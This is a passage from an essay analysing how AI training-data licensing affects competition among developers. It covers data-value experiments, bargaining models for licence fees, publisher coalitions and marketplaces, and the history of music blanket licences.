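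Deliberately signing licences to change the law would also be a poor investment for any one company. Suppose a developer faces $10 billion of possible damages, and signing a prominent training licence raises its chance of losing in court by one percentage point. That adds $100 million to its expected damages, twice what OpenAI pays News Corp in a year, on top of the licence fee. As with paying for exclusivity, every large developer would benefit from keeping start-ups out, including those that signed nothing, so each would do better to let another company set the precedent.

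Anthropic's warning to the US Copyright Office about the cost of licences and the research Meta paid for also make such a plan seem less likely. A company that wanted courts to make everyone pay would have little reason to argue against payment, except perhaps to protect itself in its own cases.

Incumbents' licence payments could leave newcomers worse off whatever the motive for paying. If judges do count these payments as evidence, those made out of caution will count as much as those made to hurt rivals. Lemley and Noti-Victor therefore put much weight on changing how courts treat licences, since private deals outside a lawsuit need no judge's approval. Their remedy would leave owners free to sell training rights, but would stop them from using one developer's payments as evidence against another. Owners with a real licensing business would lose income, because some developers that now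 pay would presumably stop.

Legal certainty also costs a small company more relative to its size. OpenAI can pay $50 million a year to remove the risk of a lawsuit from one large publisher, and can defend itself against the copyright owners it does not pay. A start-up that can do neither has to train on less data, use unlicensed work and hope the owners don't notice, or build on a model whose developer has already taken the legal risk.

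## How much licensed data matters to a model's performance

Fees, exclusive contracts and court rulings on licences can concentrate AI development only if licensed data makes a model noticeably better and rivals cannot get the same improvement another way. Sag doubts that any publisher has enough text to make that much difference. He and Peter Yu calculated that The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3. Their figure implies that the paper publishes about 100,000 words a day, so 150 years of articles would come to about 7 billion tokens, or 0.05% of Llama 3's training data.

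Sag accepts that the Times may still be worth paying for because of its quality. But he thinks a few such archives could never replace the open web, partly because a general-purpose model needs more varied text than newspapers contain.

### Single works and whole archives

Training data is valuable in aggregate, but by Sag's estimate any one book or post adds approximately nothing. One way to value part of a training set is to ask how much worse the model would be without it:

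**value of A = V(S) − V(S without A)**

where S is the whole training set, A is the part in question, and V is the performance of a model trained on the data in brackets. Suppose 100 articles report the side effects of a drug. If A is one of them, the model can learn the same facts from the other 99, so the value of A is close to zero. If A is all 100, the model may never learn those facts. An archive can therefore be worth much more than the sum of what its articles are worth one at a time.

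An archive's value to a model depends on how much of its information is unavailable elsewhere, as well as on its size. Dozens of outlets report a presidential speech, so a large archive of general news may add little, while a medical publisher may hold the only full account of a clinical trial. The most direct way to measure what an archive adds is to train otherwise identical models with and without it.

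### Models trained on openly licensed text

A developer that buys no licences could train only on text that anyone may use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, old books, software and transcripts of YouTube videos. Some of it is in the public domain, and the rest carries an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose.

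The Common Pile v0.1 tested the quality of its openly licensed text by training models of the same design, each with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The Common Pile model beat those trained on three earlier openly licensed collections, including Common Corpus, on every benchmark. The model trained on FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages chosen without regard to licence, did best on most benchmarks. The Common Pile model beat it on scientific and scholarly questions but did clearly worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because the Common Pile contains little text from personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport. Few large rights holders other than Reddit sell that kind of writing.

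Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger, 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training compute, including Meta's original Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks. The second, trained on 2 trillion, was competitive with Llama 2. The comparison models were all trained on unlicensed text, but they dated from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a newer model that Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most benchmarks.

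The Comma models are good evidence that a small developer can build a useful model without paying for text, but weaker evidence about frontier models, because the supply of openly licensed text is limited. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens, and heavy repetition brings diminishing returns. Qwen3 had both more data and far more computing, so comparing it with the Comma models cannot separate the effects of the two.

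Successors in 2026 have not removed this limit. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on about 170 billion tokens from the Common Pile. It was the best openly licensed model of its size, but it trailed Comma and models trained on legally riskier data.

Developers also disagree about which text is safe to use. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a collection that prioritises Dutch and leaves out text under "share-alike" licences, including the kind Wikipedia uses. These licences require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms, and the collection's makers feared that this would apply to a model trained on the text. The Common Pile accepts share-alike text. Common Corpus is about the same size but covers more languages, and Kandpal and colleagues point out that it does not record the licence of every document.

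### Adding and removing copyrighted text

Developers seldom have to choose between the whole web and openly licensed text. In the EU, for example, they may generally have to leave out only the work of owners who object. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested how leaving out such work affects a model's performance. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each from a collection of educational web pages. For one model, they removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the collection by 8%.

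The model trained with the blocked sites averaged 42.5 across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the model trained without them averaged 42.8. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well gave an average of 42.6. These differences are too small to mean much.

News survived the filtering partly because other websites republish it. Removing blocked sites reduced the share of documents with a long passage matching a Times article only from 0.354% to 0.267%. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can do without publishers' own websites, but not that it can do without journalism. The model trained without blocked sites correctly answered 27.5% of questions about individual Times articles, compared with 28.9% for the model trained with them.

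Adding medical sites that had been blocked improved a model's scores more than adding news did. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens without blocked sites, then added blocked medical sites to its last 100 billion. It scored 63.0 on questions about biomedical research, against 61.4 for a model trained without those sites, and 46.9 against 44.5 on health and science claims. Adding news had no comparable effect. The biomedical gain did not appear in a shorter training run, and all of these models are far smaller than a frontier model, so the result only modestly supports the idea that specialised archives are harder to replace.

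Copyrighted text had a larger effect in Norwegian. The National Library of Norway holds digital copies of almost all books in the language and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues used these copies, with rights holders' consent, to train models with 7 billion parameters. They compared these models with a baseline trained without publishers' copyrighted books and newspapers.

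| Text added to the baseline | Words added | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full collection, including more foreign-language text | 42 billion | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20 billion | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9 billion | +6.37% |
| Non-fiction books | 12 billion | +3.22% |
| Fiction | 5 billion | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone produced nearly all of the gain. Some of that gain may be due to quantity, though. The full collection had twice as many words as the baseline, so its model repeated text less often, and the models in the other rows trained for about 16% longer than the baseline. Norwegian also has far fewer publications than English, so each one has fewer substitutes.

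The gap almost disappeared when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model trained mainly on English. Mistral may already have been trained on similar material, or extra text may add less to a model already trained on a lot of text. Either would help a newcomer that builds on open weights.

After seeing the results, some Norwegian rights holders objected to the release of even the baseline model, which was trained on some of their newspapers. The team removed about a billion words from the training data and retrained the models, which performed about as well as before.

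In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested commercial models on 12,916 books, about half of them from Books3, a collection of roughly 196,000 pirated books. They gave each model a passage with a character's name missing and asked it to fill in the name. Famous books are easier for a model whether or not it was trained on them, so they isolated the effect of Books3 using the fact that it contains many more books from some years than from others. Inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy by 21–23% for OpenAI's models and by 7–9% for Claude, Gemini and the larger of two Llama models, but had no detectable effect on the smaller one. The gain was greater for less popular books, which have fewer reviews and summaries.

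Jia and Nagaraj say this refutes the claim that any single source has a negligible effect. Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, replies that they measured memorisation, which reveals almost nothing about how well a model translates, drafts or summarises. His objection is sound, but their study shows that one large collection can measurably affect a commercial model. *Stacked from One* (2026) provides a little evidence of a wider benefit, reporting that models built for long documents predicted text less accurately when trained without Books3.

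One Meta employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books", in a message that the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, quotes from the *Kadrey* case. When licensing books from publishers proved harder than it had expected, Meta gave up and downloaded them from pirate libraries instead, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

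Permission would be even scarcer for images. Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025), in *AI needs better data than the law allows*, examined LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion images, and found that fewer than 0.01% were clearly licensed for unrestricted use, or fewer than 500,000 images. Keeping only those would also change the mix of what the images show, more than letting owners opt out would. They measured the make-up of the data, not the quality of models trained on it. Openly available images are easier to find elsewhere. Kandpal and colleagues mention a separate collection of about 70 million images under Creative Commons licences, though some of those licences carry restrictions.

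### Crawler blocks and substitute data

Licences could become more valuable as more websites block crawlers. Fan and colleagues trace the trend to mid-2023 and report that by April 2024 blocks covered 5–7% of the tokens in three major web collections. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described rights holders as rapidly restricting access to their data. If smaller sites follow the large ones, they will remove some of the substitutes that made losing big publishers so harmless in the experiment.

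Blocks on crawlers affect developers that respect them more than those that don't. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports that bots complied less as the instructions became stricter, and that some posed as other bots. Blocks also do little about pages already copied. Common Crawl checks a site's instructions only when it visits, so its older snapshots still contain pages from sites that have since opted out.

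Newcomers can use those snapshots too, although some choose not to. The Swiss team behind Apertus applied the blocks in force in January 2025 to pages collected as far back as 2013 (*Apertus*, 2025). The model's EU summary still lists more than 10 trillion tokens, so respecting opt-outs did not leave the team short of text.

Developers can generate some of the data they lack. Synthetic data is useful for adding examples of a task, though a newcomer may have to use a competitor's model to generate it. Kandpal and colleagues left synthetic data out of the Common Pile because nobody has settled whether text from a model trained on unlicensed works can carry an open licence.

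Data written by people avoids that problem. The Norwegian team had research assistants write nearly 5,000 instructions with good responses, and training on these seemed to narrow the gap between the models with and without publishers' text. A start-up can hire experts as easily as it can rent chips, but Mercor's revenue of $450 million a year suggests that frontier developers buy expert work on a scale few newcomers could match. Neither kind of data can replace news reports about current events.

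### Fresh content and retrieval

Data also loses value with age, though training text presumably ages far more slowly than the click records in Peukert's news experiment, which lost their value within a day and a half. Even rapid ageing would have mixed effects on competition. If an archive lost its value within months, buying it would not give a developer a lasting advantage, and a newcomer would need only current material to catch up. But the newcomer would have to keep buying new material, which would favour companies with steady revenue.

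The ageing of data matters most in retrieval. Sag gives the example of asking Claude why a court let Google keep its Chrome browser. Claude drew on about a dozen news sources to answer. Losing one of those publishers would hardly affect that answer, but losing a town's only newspaper would have a greater effect on answers about the town.

Retrieval can also reduce the need for training data. A model that can look up a book's text does not need to have memorised the names in it, so a developer could later gain part of the advantage that Jia and Nagaraj measured by buying access to the text. A start-up could combine an open-weight model with a few licensed feeds and spend nothing on archives. Fresh licensed content is therefore likely to matter more than licensed training data for assistants that answer questions about current events, but it is likely to matter much less for models that write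 software.

### Whether data is a barrier to entry

In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, Abbott and Marar argue that it is not. They write for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours free markets. In their view, developers can scrape, buy or license the data they need, and owners have good reason to sell to small companies as well as large ones because they can sell the same data many times. They expect synthetic data and more specialised models to reduce how much data developers need, and think having the right data matters more than having a lot of it.

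Abbott and Marar's best evidence is how quickly other developers caught up with OpenAI. GPT-4 had a large lead in September 2023, but by November 2024 seventeen laboratories had produced models that surpassed it. Users were slower to switch, and Abbott and Marar report that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, both built on OpenAI's models, still held 73.9% of the chatbot market in December 2025. If many companies can match the leader's model but few can win its customers, something other than data is probably keeping the market concentrated.

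More recent rankings also fit their argument. On 17 November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, and the research group Epoch AI found the two roughly level. That month the press reported for the first time that Anthropic had paid a news publisher, in this case for election data to use in answers. OpenAI had announced far more content deals, so a long list of licences evidently did not put a company ahead.

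Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated from Artificial Analysis's scores in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best closed models by about three months. Its developer, Moonshot, is not a party to any of the best-known licensing deals. Amazon pays The New York Times for training rights, but its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind the best closed models.

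These rankings cannot show that copyrighted text is unimportant, because the leaders trained on a great deal of it without permission. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) observes that most large-scale pretraining still relies on text collected in bulk with little regard for licences. Some of that text may not have been public. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised passages from 34 books published by O'Reilly Media, which O'Reilly founded. GPT-4o scored 82% on the paywalled parts, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

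Abbott and Marar's argument depends on this free supply, because they count scraping among the ways a newcomer can get data. They also write that anyone can scrape the public Facebook and Instagram posts that Meta uses, but this is harder in practice. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, and with them much of social media. If courts required a licence for every training copy, the seventeen laboratories would be poor evidence of how many companies could still enter.

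The disagreement is partly about what counts as a barrier to entry. Abbott and Marar call an entry cost a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than they would be after a government remedy. They treat the price of data as an ordinary capital cost that investors can cover, and note that Anthropic had raised $5 billion and Mistral $553 million by March 2024. Under this definition, a very large licensing bill might not be a barrier, even though it would reduce the number of companies able to train a model.

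*Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* (Marty and Warin, 2025) takes the opposite view. Marty and Warin argue that large private datasets and computing clusters reinforce each other, and that efficient newcomers such as China's DeepSeek can reduce this advantage but not remove it. Because they treat the two inputs together, it is hard to tell from their argument how much data would matter to a company that already had the computing power.

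Marty and Warin also borrow from European competition law the idea of a "quasi-essential" input, which a company can do without only by offering customers a less attractive product. Experiments so far suggest that general news archives do not meet even that standard for training in English. Medical publishing may come closer, since a model trained without it could still answer most people's questions but give doctors a reason to choose a competitor.

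## Who holds the bargaining power in a licensing deal

A developer has no reason to pay more for an archive than it would lose by doing without it, which sets an upper limit on the price. How far below that limit the price falls depends on what each side could do if the talks failed. A developer that can scrape most of the archive's articles from the web has a good alternative to paying, and a newspaper that can afford to sue has a better alternative to a deal than one that can't.

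### How alternatives set the price

Suppose an archive is worth 100 to a developer with a licence. Without one, the developer can scrape material worth only 70, because some of the best articles are behind a paywall. It expects to pay 10 in damages and 10 in legal costs, which leaves it with 50. The publisher expects to receive the 10 in damages. Together they would have 60 without a deal and 100 with one, so a deal gains them 40. If they split the gain equally, the publisher gets 20 on top of the 10 it expected in damages, so the licence fee is 30.

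The same reasoning gives a general formula:

**fee = (V − D + S) / 2**

where V is what the licensed archive is worth to the developer, D is what the developer would have without a deal, and S is what the seller would have without one. The table applies it to four situations.

| Situation | Developer without a deal | Publisher without a deal | Gain from agreeing | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping is possible but legally risky | 50 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
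| Scraping is lawful | 70 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Scraping is impossible | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Scraping is impossible, but a similar archive is for sale | 60 | 0 | 40 | 20 |

Court rulings can therefore change the price of a licence even for companies that never go to court. Stanciuc (2026), in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*, reports that the US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI in one case, arguing that training on publishers' work can be fair use. If courts agreed, the fee in the example would fall by half.

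A publisher that could block all scraping would do much better, but few can. The rate at which AI bots bypass websites' voluntary access restrictions rose from 3.3% to 12.9% in six months, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*. Most newspapers would not get a fee of 50 even if they could block all scraping, because the developer could buy a competitor's archive instead.

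The equal split is an assumption. The side that can wait longer usually gets more than half, and a frontier developer can probably wait longer than a newspaper that is losing readers.

### Why a single author gets no offer

Suppose one novel adds $5 to the value of a model, and a contract costs $1,000 to negotiate. No fee could leave both sides better off, so the developer makes no offer, even if its staff think authors deserve to be paid.

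Cheaper negotiation would help only a little. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) propose in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* that AI agents bargain for individual creators. If such an agent cost nothing to use, this novel's author could expect $2.50.

A hundred thousand authors negotiating together would have much more bargaining power than one author alone. Losing all their novels might cost the developer $50 million, far more than 100,000 times the $5 cost of losing one author's work, because the remaining books could no longer make up for the missing ones. If the developer and the group split the $50 million equally, each author would get about $250.

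Authors have received substantial payments when their claims or books were pooled. A class action combined their claims against Anthropic and led to a settlement, and HarperCollins licensed many titles to Microsoft at once. Such arrangements are uncommon, and few of the known deals mention sharing revenue with the people who made the material.

### Large and small publishers

Private deals typically go to publishers with national or global brands, which are also the most able to sue, as Radsch points out for Brookings. The example suggests why, since if talks fail, a credible lawsuit leaves the developer with less and the publisher with more. OpenAI has signed around 20 deals with publishers and faces a similar number of active lawsuits, according to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026). People Inc. receives at least $16 million a year from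 OpenAI, Digital Content Next reports. Reddit has no copyright to sue over, but it can make its users' posts hard to collect in bulk.

Local newspapers, regional broadcasters and publishers in languages other than English are largely absent from the market. They are in much the same position as a single author, though a town's only newspaper might do better if developers needed it for retrieval.

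Google has begun to pay some smaller publishers, on terms it sets. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes a pilot that pays when Google judges that a publisher's content has contributed significantly to an AI answer. Publishers see a monthly total but not how Google calculated it. Google has approached at least dozens of publishers, and the offer has appealed more to small and mid-sized ones than to large ones. That makes sense if small publishers would otherwise get nothing. Google's hold over search already gives it free use of many of their pages, so it has little reason to offer much. The CMA's opt-out order should strengthen publishers' position in Britain.

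### What few buyers do to prices

Only a few companies buy content on a large scale. In most markets, having few buyers lowers the price because fewer bidders compete for what is being sold. But a publisher can license the same archive to both OpenAI and Google, so neither has to outbid the other. A third buyer would pay the publisher another fee without necessarily raising the first two.

Having few buyers still weakens a publisher, because losing any one of them would cut its income more, which puts it under pressure to accept a poor offer. If all customers paid the same amount, losing one would cut licensing income by half for a publisher with two customers and by 2% for a publisher with fifty. Early deals can also become the benchmark for later ones, and Radsch expects the prices that developers and publishers are agreeing now to be hard to change.

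Competition among sellers may lower prices even more. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that, because an extra copy of information costs almost nothing, sellers in a competitive market undercut each other until the price is close to zero. Producers therefore earn a return only if something limits the competition, such as copyright, secrecy or a monopoly. They expect AI to weaken these protections by making it easier to extract value from material that copyright does not cover. Per-use fees could also push prices down. EMARKETER's *Usage-based deals could reshape AI content monetization models* predicts that AI companies may favour the cheapest sources and start a price war among websites.

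Low prices help newcomers only if newcomers can get them too. Google's bargaining advantage comes from its search engine, which a start-up cannot copy. A publisher that earns little from powerful buyers may try to charge weaker buyers more, which economists call a waterbed effect. Most prices are secret, so there is no way to tell whether this is happening in AI licensing.

### Whether strong sellers hold developers in check

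If a publisher raises its fee from 30 to 50, a frontier developer that pays it earns 20 less but faces no new competitors. If the publisher also charges newcomers 50, some of them will give up. Strong sellers can therefore reduce frontier developers' profits while protecting those developers' market position, unless the sellers charge small buyers less.

Some of the strongest sellers are in music, where three companies control much of the recorded music that a developer would want. Jurcys and Fenwick quote a Suno investor who said they probably would not have invested if the start-up had begun with record-company deals. Suno trained on the companies' music first, and Warner licensed to it only after suing. By then Suno had a product and money, so its deal with Warner is weak evidence of whether a newcomer could have afforded a licence at the start.

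Small developers can also fail to get a deal for the same reason as the single author. If the numbers in the first example are in millions of dollars, a deal with a start-up that has a thousandth of the business would produce a gain of only $40,000. That is less than the illustrative $100,000 cost of a contract, so neither side would bother.

Small developers' need for a licence is less clear. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), Radsch says that smaller AI companies cannot take the legal risk of using data without permission. But Jing argues that nobody has much reason to sue them. Both could be right about different companies. A start-up that sells to banks or hospitals may need to show where its data came from, while one with a free app may not.

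Radsch wants developers to pay but warns against a system that "entrenches the power of big AI". Radsch's suggestions include heavier duties for companies above a certain size, like those the EU places on very large online platforms. A size threshold would address the problem that stronger sellers create for newcomers, but a start-up that grew past it could suddenly face a large bill.

### The SPUR coalition

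Publishers have begun to work together on the terms of AI licensing. The BBC, the Financial Times, The Guardian, Sky News and The Telegraph founded Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR) in February 2026. In October more than 40 members joined, including The New York Times, The Economist and Agence France-Presse. That brought the total to over 80, in more than 20 countries.

SPUR writes shared rules and technical standards. It does not sell licences, and its members still make their own deals. Its first standard, launched in October, gives developers a way to record each time their systems retrieve an article, use it in an answer, cite it or show it to a user. The records then go to the publisher.

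This could raise prices, because publishers now know much less than developers about how AI systems use their work. Radsch calls this "negotiating blind". Suppose the publisher in the first example wrongly believes that its archive is worth only 60 to the developer. It would see no gain to share and might accept little more than the 10 it expects in damages. With good records, the publisher would know that the archive was worth more. Some publishers, however, could learn that developers hardly use their articles, which would weaken their bargaining position.

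The standard works only if developers agree to send the records, and it covers retrieval much better than training. It could reduce T, the cost of arranging licences, for newcomers if it spared them from building a different reporting system for each publisher. But each publisher would still set its own fee.

### Collective bargaining over data

Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to pool their rights in organisations that bargain with AI companies. These organisations would negotiate payment, what developers may do with the data and what developers must report. Without them, Vincent and colleagues argue, the companies best able to collect and process information will capture most of its value, and everyone else will have little reason to produce more.

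Their argument is theoretical, and it openly relies on making the market for information less competitive. Suppose, for illustration, that two newspapers cover much the same events and developers cannot scrape either. One archive is worth 100 to a developer, and both together are worth 110. A developer that already has one gains only 10 from the other, so each newspaper can expect a fee of about 5. If the newspapers bargain together and threaten to withhold both archives, the developer could lose the whole 110, and the joint fee rises to 55. That is more than five times the roughly 10 they would earn in total by bargaining separately for the same archives.

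The calculation is the same for the newspapers as for the 100,000 authors, but competition authorities may see them differently. The authors would get no offer on their own, while the newspapers would be competitors agreeing on a price, which US antitrust law generally forbids. SPUR avoids much of this risk by leaving deals to its members, though competitors that meet to discuss licensing still have to be careful about discussing prices. Jurcys and Fenwick warn that AI agents bargaining for different creators could also collude.

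Vincent and colleagues therefore want governments to create "safe harbours", rules that specify which joint ventures are legal. Radsch supports similar exemptions and points to proposals in California and Oregon and to the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a proposal in the US Congress to let publishers bargain jointly with platforms. The Open Markets Institute says collective bargaining has proved effective in Australia and Canada, where the laws covered news on search engines and social media. But a group of sellers is strong only if the buyer cannot easily do without what they sell, and Meta responded to Canada's law in 2023 by removing news from Facebook and Instagram there.

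Joint bargaining also works badly when developers can train on the material without permission, so Vincent and colleagues advise producers to release their work in ways that prevent this. Some publishers already license jointly through the Internet Licensing Collective. It signed Yahoo as its first licensee in November 2026, according to Guaglione (2026), *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*.

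A strong group of sellers could make it easier or harder for small developers to enter the market. Vincent and colleagues recommend that small developers build relationships with particular data organisations, which would save them from approaching thousands of owners. But the developers would still have to pay the group's price, and a group that can get 55 where its members would get 10 on their own has little reason to charge less unless its rules require it.

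### Marketplaces and the companies that run them

The number of companies that connect publishers with AI developers has grown since 2024 from a handful of start-ups to more than a dozen businesses. *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, a 2026 report by Radsch and Karina Montoya for the Open Markets Institute, gives the fullest account of them, based on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing start-ups. It describes these companies as a middle tier of the market, between the large private deals and the majority of publishers and creators, who receive nothing.

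Microsoft opened its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026 with eight invited publishers. The company says it will support publishers of all sizes, and the marketplace initially supplies Microsoft's Copilot assistant, according to Publishers Weekly's *Microsoft, Amazon Plan AI Content Marketplaces*. The same month, Amazon told publishing executives that it was planning a marketplace too, according to a report by The Information cited in Khaleej Times' *Amazon plans to launch AI content marketplace* (2026). Both companies also stand to gain more cloud customers, as Digiday's *The case for and against publisher content marketplaces* explains.

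Cloudflare, which provides security and other services to roughly a fifth of the internet, offers a simpler arrangement. Its *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) describes how a site owner sets a price and chooses which crawlers must pay it. A crawler can accept the price automatically when it requests a page. Cloudflare then bills the AI company and pays the publisher.

The minimum price in Cloudflare's system is $0.001 a page, according to Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*. At that price, a million pages would bring in $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its undisclosed share. In November 2026 the system was still in closed beta, and Cloudflare had not named any crawler that pays. A developer that stores a page pays only once, however many answers it draws from the copy. Cloudflare is now testing payment for each use instead.

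Radsch's main objection is that publishers face a "double bind". AI answers reduce visits to their websites, so they need licensing income, but they increasingly have to get it through the companies that provide those answers. Microsoft both runs a marketplace and buys from it, so it has an interest in low prices. Such marketplaces could develop as online advertising did. According to a white paper on Cloudflare from Washington Monthly (2026), automated advertising systems at first helped small newspapers that lacked the expertise to sell ads online, but later harmed them.

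Middlemen can also make licences more expensive. TollBit charges publishers nothing, but ProRata keeps half of the revenue. If a publisher wants $1 for an article and the middleman keeps 50%, the developer has to pay $2. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare Wades Into the Battle Over AI Consent and Compensation* observes that Cloudflare's reach could let it set the standard for how much other middlemen take. The Open Markets Institute's *Joint White Paper Plots Sustainable Path for AI, Cloudflare, and the Future* recommends limiting infrastructure companies' control over prices and access.

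### How marketplaces could help newcomers

Marketplaces could make licensing cheaper for start-ups. A start-up could accept one set of terms instead of negotiating with each publisher, and it could buy a few pages at a time instead of paying a flat fee for a whole archive.

Radsch accepts much of this case. Small AI companies have no large teams to negotiate deals, and even OpenAI has only a couple of people negotiating with publishers. Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* names two smaller companies, Ceramic.ai and You.com, as partners in its experiments with payment for use. Ceramic's model would pay publishers according to the number of queries. Small publishers also benefit, because they can sell without a legal department. Radsch says a Danish collective representing 99% of the country's publishers has signed up with ProRata.

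Per-page prices could make even training data affordable. Ten trillion tokens is about 10 billion web pages of 750 words, which would cost $10 million at the minimum price. That is roughly the cost of the computing needed to train a modest model from scratch. But the total would be this low only if every site charged the minimum and the payment included permission to train. Owners of valuable archives would presumably charge far more, and at ten cents a page the same text would cost $1 billion.

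So far, the market is short of buyers, not sellers. TollBit has tracked around 40 services that scrape websites for AI companies, and the lawyer Alan Chapell told Digiday that "the black market is the marketplace". If publishers manage to close off the supply of scraped data, marketplaces will matter more to newcomers, and so will who owns them. A start-up that bought its data through Microsoft's marketplace would depend on a competitor for its supply and might reveal to that competitor what it was building.

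## Blanket licences in music and the antitrust limits on them

American songwriters faced the single author's problem more than a century ago. The fee for playing a song one time in a restaurant was less than the cost of a contract, so songwriters began to license their work jointly. This gave one organisation considerable power over the price. Since 1941 the US government has limited this power through court orders that require the two largest sellers to license anyone who applies. Music therefore offers decades of evidence on whether collective licensing can stay open to newcomers.

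### Why songwriters sell together

Since 1897, US copyright law has let the owner of a song charge for performing it publicly for profit, but collecting the money was hard. The U.S. Supreme Court later described a market with thousands of users, thousands of owners and millions of compositions. A radio station clearing songs one by one would have had to find each song's owner and agree a price before playing it. To catch those who didn't pay, each songwriter would have had to listen to every station and visit every dance hall.

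Wu (2004), in *Copyright's Communications Policy*, recounts that in 1913 the composer Victor Herbert was dining at Shanley's Restaurant in New York when the orchestra played one of his songs. The owner told him that the performance was not "for profit", because nobody had paid to come in. The following year Herbert and others founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP), with 170 writers and composers and 22 publishers. It was the first American performing rights organisation (PRO), a body that licenses public performances for many songwriters and publishers at once. In 1917 the Supreme Court ruled for Herbert in his case against Shanley's. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that restaurants provide music to make money, whether or not they charge at the door.

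ASCAP sold blanket licences, which let the buyer play any song in ASCAP's repertoire as often as the buyer liked for a set period. The fee is usually a share of the buyer's revenue, though it can be a flat sum. From 2026 to 2029, BMI, ASCAP's main competitor, charges commercial radio stations 2.20% of revenue, with a minimum of $773 a year, according to Radio Ink's *BMI, ASCAP Secure Big Radio Rate Hikes With RMLC Settlements*. Before any deductions, a station with revenue of $1 million pays $22,000. The minimum affects only stations with less than about $35,000 of revenue, so a newcomer's bill starts very low, unlike the flat fee for a large news archive.

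PROs divide the money according to what users play, as far as they can find out. Streaming services send them detailed lists. For live music, BMI identifies the 300 highest-earning tours and festivals each quarter and asks the performers what they played. It told the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) that tracking every live performance would cost more than the extra royalties were worth. A small venue's fee can therefore go largely to people whose songs nobody played there. The National Independent Venue Association said that performers at these venues had written 94% of the songs they played, and that many of them belonged to no PRO.

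The more serious harm is to price competition. If each songwriter set a separate price, a station could save money by replacing an expensive song with a cheaper one. Under a blanket licence it saves nothing by doing so, which leaves songwriters no reason to undercut each other. Earl adds in *Regulating the Blanket License* that ASCAP originally held its members' rights exclusively, so a station could not buy a licence directly from a songwriter. Anyone who wanted a few ASCAP songs had to buy a licence for all of them.

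### Radio's fight with ASCAP

At first, ASCAP offered radio stations licences for free or at very low prices, but many stations refused them. In 1923, 54 broadcasters met in Chicago and formed the National Association of Broadcasters, whose first priority was to exempt radio from copyright. Congress did not pass the association's bill. ASCAP then brought a test case against a Cincinnati station that had broadcast a song called "Dreamy Melody" without a licence, and a federal appeals court held that a broadcast was a public performance for profit. By 1931 most stations were beginning to pay.

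The broadcasters kept trying to weaken ASCAP. They had bills against it introduced in 35 states and passed in ten, but courts found that federal law overrode the state laws. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case in 1934 and asked for an adjournment after two weeks of trial.

The broadcasters made progress only once they had other music to play. In 1939, after ASCAP tried to double its radio fees, they set up a rival PRO, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI). BMI signed many writers of country music and rhythm and blues whom ASCAP had kept out by admitting only songwriters with at least five hits. For about a year, stations boycotted ASCAP and played BMI's songs and songs out of copyright. An ASCAP lawyer later said the boycott had made radio sets much less valuable to people who enjoyed the best popular music, but some stations reported their listeners liked the change.

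Radio stations could do without ASCAP's music, much as a developer can do without a newspaper archive it would like to have. But they could do so only because the whole industry had paid to create an alternative, BMI, which a single new station could hardly have founded alone.

BMI posed a danger to newcomers too, because the established broadcasters that owned it could have used its songs to keep out a new kind of broadcaster. Microsoft could in principle favour itself in a similar way in the content marketplace it runs. Noti-Victor and Tang (2024), in *Antitrust Regulation of Copyright Markets*, point out that the government dealt with both dangers in 1941 by suing BMI as well as ASCAP.

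### How the consent decrees work

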